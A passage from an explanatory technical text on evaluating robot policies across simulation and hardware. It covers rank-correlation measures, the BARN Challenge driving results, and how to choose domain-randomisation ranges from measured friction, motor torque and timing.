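The percentages are consistent with 30 trials per gripper. Assuming that number, the gain in lifts is 27 ± 24 percentage points and the fall in safety stops is 37 ± 22 points, so the evidence for safer contact is stronger than the evidence for more lifts. The flexible gripper made the same error in height less harmful, but the policy did not change, so neither result shows that it generalised better.

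A policy can be just as sensitive to a small shift in the camera's position. *Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* (2026) changed one condition at a time in a real gear-assembly task, with 20 trials per condition. Moving the camera 2 cm sideways cut the success rate of a PPO policy that used estimated object positions from 90% to 10%. The paper's own method still succeeded 90% of the time. Twenty trials are enough to detect a drop as large as the PPO policy's, but not to distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% one.

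### Do simulated rankings hold on hardware?

A simulator can get every score wrong and still rank the policies correctly. Spearman's correlation measures this agreement. If d is the difference between a policy's rank in simulation and its rank on hardware, then for n policies without ties

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed ones give −1, and unrelated ones average 0. Another measure, the mean maximum rank violation, also accounts for the size of each mistake. As *SimFoundry* (2026) defines it, the tester finds the largest difference in real score between each policy and any policy that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences. Ranking a useless policy above a good one therefore raises the result much more than swapping two nearly equal policies.

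#### Robot arms

The evidence is most encouraging for robot arms. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested five policies on the same 45 layouts in simulation and on a real arm. The two rankings were identical, which had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance, although every policy scored higher in simulation. *DREAM* (2026) also found matching rankings for three types of policy on two tasks, but its simulated scores were mostly 7 to 14 points too low. Because some simulators score policies too high and others too low, a tester needs some physical trials to correct the error.

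Rankings can be identical even when the hardware results don't establish the order. On the real arm in *SO-101 Bench*, the best policy succeeded on 29 of the 45 layouts and the second-best on 24, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.30).

*MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between its simulated results and 752 physical picking trials, with less certain agreement for opening and closing things. *AnyRank* (2026) reports less encouraging results for tests with widely varied starting conditions. In one set of policies, the correlation was high only because one policy performed very differently from the rest. Without that policy, neither earlier physical trials nor simulated trials in a learned world model ranked the others well. A high correlation across policies of very different quality is therefore weak evidence that a simulator can show which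 of two good policies is better.

Physical trials have the same problem at realistic sample sizes. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) reports that researchers typically compare manipulation policies on only 20 to 30 physical trials, and *AnyRank* describes two policies that could not be told apart after 50 trials each.

#### Driving through narrow gaps

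The ranking did not hold in the BARN Challenge, a robot driving contest. Two reports titled *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* describe it, one by Xiao, Xu and colleagues on the 2025 contest and one by Xiao and colleagues on the 2026 contest. Each team's software first drove a simulated Jackal robot through 50 unfamiliar obstacle fields, ten times each. The finalists' software then drove two real Jackals through three courses made of cardboard boxes, with a few centimetres of clearance. The best three of five timed trials on each course counted.

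| Contest | Finalist | Simulated score, out of 0.5 | Physical successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | RobotiXX | 0.487 | 3 of 9 |
| 2025 | EW-Glab | 0.474 | 1 of 9 |
| 2025 | RRSL | 0.356 | 7 of 9 |
| 2025 | UVA AMR | 0.348 | 1 of 9 |
| 2026 | IN2BOT | 0.498 | 7 of 9 |
| 2026 | EW-Glab | 0.488 | 5 of 9 |
| 2026 | UFAM + INDT | 0.481 | 0 of 9 |
| 2026 | Team Robo | 0.452 | 3 of 9 |

For 2025, the differences between the four finalists' official ranks are 1, 2, 2 and 1, so Σd² = 10 and ρ = 0. For 2026, ρ = 0.8. The mean maximum rank violation was 0.44 in 2025 and 0.17 in 2026. With only four finalists, a random order would reach a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six, so even the 2026 result is weak evidence that the ranking holds.

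UFAM + INDT's result is more informative than either correlation. Each simulated success earned at most 0.5, so a score of 0.481 means the software succeeded in at least 96% of its simulated runs. On the real robots, it failed all 15 timed trials and all three untuned trials that could each have earned a bonus success. A person drove each course by remote control to set a reference time, so the courses were passable.

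All eight finalists used hand-written planners, so these results test the simulator more than they test reinforcement learning. The physical ranking also has errors, because teams could tune their software between trials, and wireless interference kept EW-Glab from connecting to its robot for most of its session on the last course in 2026. The simulated scores don't show that a planner will work on a physical robot without tuning, since only one of the 12 untuned trials that year succeeded.

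#### Policies that trained in the simulator

A policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator can also learn to exploit the simulator's errors, as the arm that trapped the ball did. Training on recorded demonstrations doesn't carry this risk, so good agreement between simulated and real results for policies trained that way, as in *DREAM*, may overstate how well a simulator ranks policies trained by reinforcement learning.

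Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, studied reinforcement-learned walking policies on one physical Unitree G1 humanoid. The policies came from late in training, when the average reward has levelled off and no longer gives a clear reason to choose one over another. The correlation between simulated and physical rankings ranged from 1.0 to −0.3, depending on the simulated score used. Their test with disturbances included only five policies, so a few swaps in rank could produce much of that range.

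They recommend a score that gives extra weight to simulated states where a policy does badly. They also try to prove that this score ranks policies at least as well as the plain average, but the proof assumes that reweighting reduces the variance of the scores, which isn't always true. For example, if a policy fails in 10% of states, reweighting the states so that failures make up 20% raises the variance from 0.09 to 0.16. Support for their score therefore has to come from the experiments.

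In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), success on a real robot arm generally rose as reinforcement learning improved the policy in simulation, though not at every saved version. The method also kept training the policy on real demonstrations, which limited how far it could drift towards behaviour that works only in simulation.

### Choose ranges from measurements

The settings for Chen and colleagues' combined tests came from earlier work on real robots. A tester who has the robot can measure it directly. For the car, the stopping-distance formula gives the friction coefficient from a skid:

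μ = v² / (2gd).

Suppose the car locks its wheels at 1 m/s and stops in 6 to 7 cm on dry parts of the warehouse floor and in 20 to 25 cm on wet parts. The friction coefficient is then about 0.73 to 0.85 when dry and 0.20 to 0.25 when wet. A test range of 0.2 to 0.85 covers the measurements, and a few settings below 0.2 would cover worse spills than those measured. Repeating the skids with worn tyres and a full load would show how much wider the range needs to be over the robot's life.

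Datasheet values are a poor substitute for calibrated ones. *Simple Torque-Observation Alignment for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Grasping with a Direct-Drive Gripper* (2026) reports that the datasheet values for two types of motor overstated torque by 38.0% and 7.8% compared with calibrated values. For the first motor, the calibrated value is 1/1.38, or 72%, of the datasheet value, so a sweep of 20% either side of the datasheet value would miss it.

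The errors were also unequal, which distorted the pattern of forces across the gripper's fingers and contributed to unbalanced grasps. A sweep that scales both motors together would miss this, so the tester should vary them separately. A low battery, however, weakens both of the car's motors at once, so sampling their strengths independently would create many cars that pull to one side for no realistic reason.

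Geometry and timing need measured ranges too. *Learning Multi-Stage Pick-and-Place with a Legged Mobile Manipulator* (2025) shifts the position and angle of the arm's mount at the start of each training episode, because an arm can't be mounted in exactly the same place twice. *UniROS* describes a simulation that matches the real robot's control loop and keeps running while the policy computes its next action. In *SO-101 Bench*, the arm holds still while the policy computes, and that time does not count towards the time limit. Pausing is reasonable for objects on a table, but not for a moving car, which keeps rolling while its policy computes.

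### What no range can include

A wider training range helps only if the simulator can vary whatever differs on the real robot. El-Hariry and colleagues varied mass and applied random pushes in simulation, but water currents, wind and sloping floors still affected their real robots. Short random pushes that cancel out over time do not prepare a policy for a current that pushes a boat steadily in one direction. Simulators also often omit backlash, the small play between gears, which no friction or motor strength setting reproduces exactly.

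Replaying commands can reveal such an omission before any policy runs on the robot. The tester records the wheel commands and path of a real drive, then sends the same commands to simulated cars whose settings span the chosen range. If the real path stays among the simulated ones, the range may be wide enough. If it falls outside them all, either the range is too narrow or the simulator is missing an effect. When no plausible range covers the real path, the tester should add the missing effect, because randomising the existing settings further would make the policy more cautious without preparing it for the real robot.
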